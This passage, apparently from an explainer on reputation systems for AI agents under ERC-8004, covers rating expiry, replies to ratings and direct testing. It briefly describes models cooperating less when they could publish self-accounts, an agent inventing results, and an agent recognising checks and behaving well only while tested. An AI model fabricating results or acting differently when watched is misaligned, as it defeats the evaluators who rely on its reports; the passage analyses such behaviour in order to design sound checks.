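Expiry makes slander more damaging at first, because Delta's good record fades just when Delta needs it. But Delta recovers faster if someone still gives it work. A coordinator that refuses every agent below 0.7 would never give Delta the 20 jobs it must do well to restore its score. Expiry also protects privacy, since the system can delete reports that no longer count.

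A right of reply matters most when the accuser saw what happened but not why. ERC-8004 lets anyone attach a response to a rating and lets reviewers withdraw their own ratings. But a response doesn't change the average, so an agent that reads only the score won't learn that Delta had an explanation. Replies can also help agents that cheat. In the donation game, some models cooperated much less once donors could publish their own accounts of what they had done. A reply should therefore change a score only when it includes something others can check, such as the library version that makes Delta's tests pass.

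Direct testing is the only one of the five that helps an agent with no history. A newcomer can show what it can do on its first day instead of waiting for 35 good reports. ERC-8004's validation registry could hold the test results, but it was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in May 2026.

Tests show what Delta can do more reliably than they show whether it is honest. If Delta invented one result in ten, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 randomly chosen checks without a false result, so 29 clean checks are good evidence that it doesn't invent results that often. An engineer would need 299 clean checks to rule out a rate of one in a hundred with the same confidence. The checks would also have to look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognised them could behave well until they were over.
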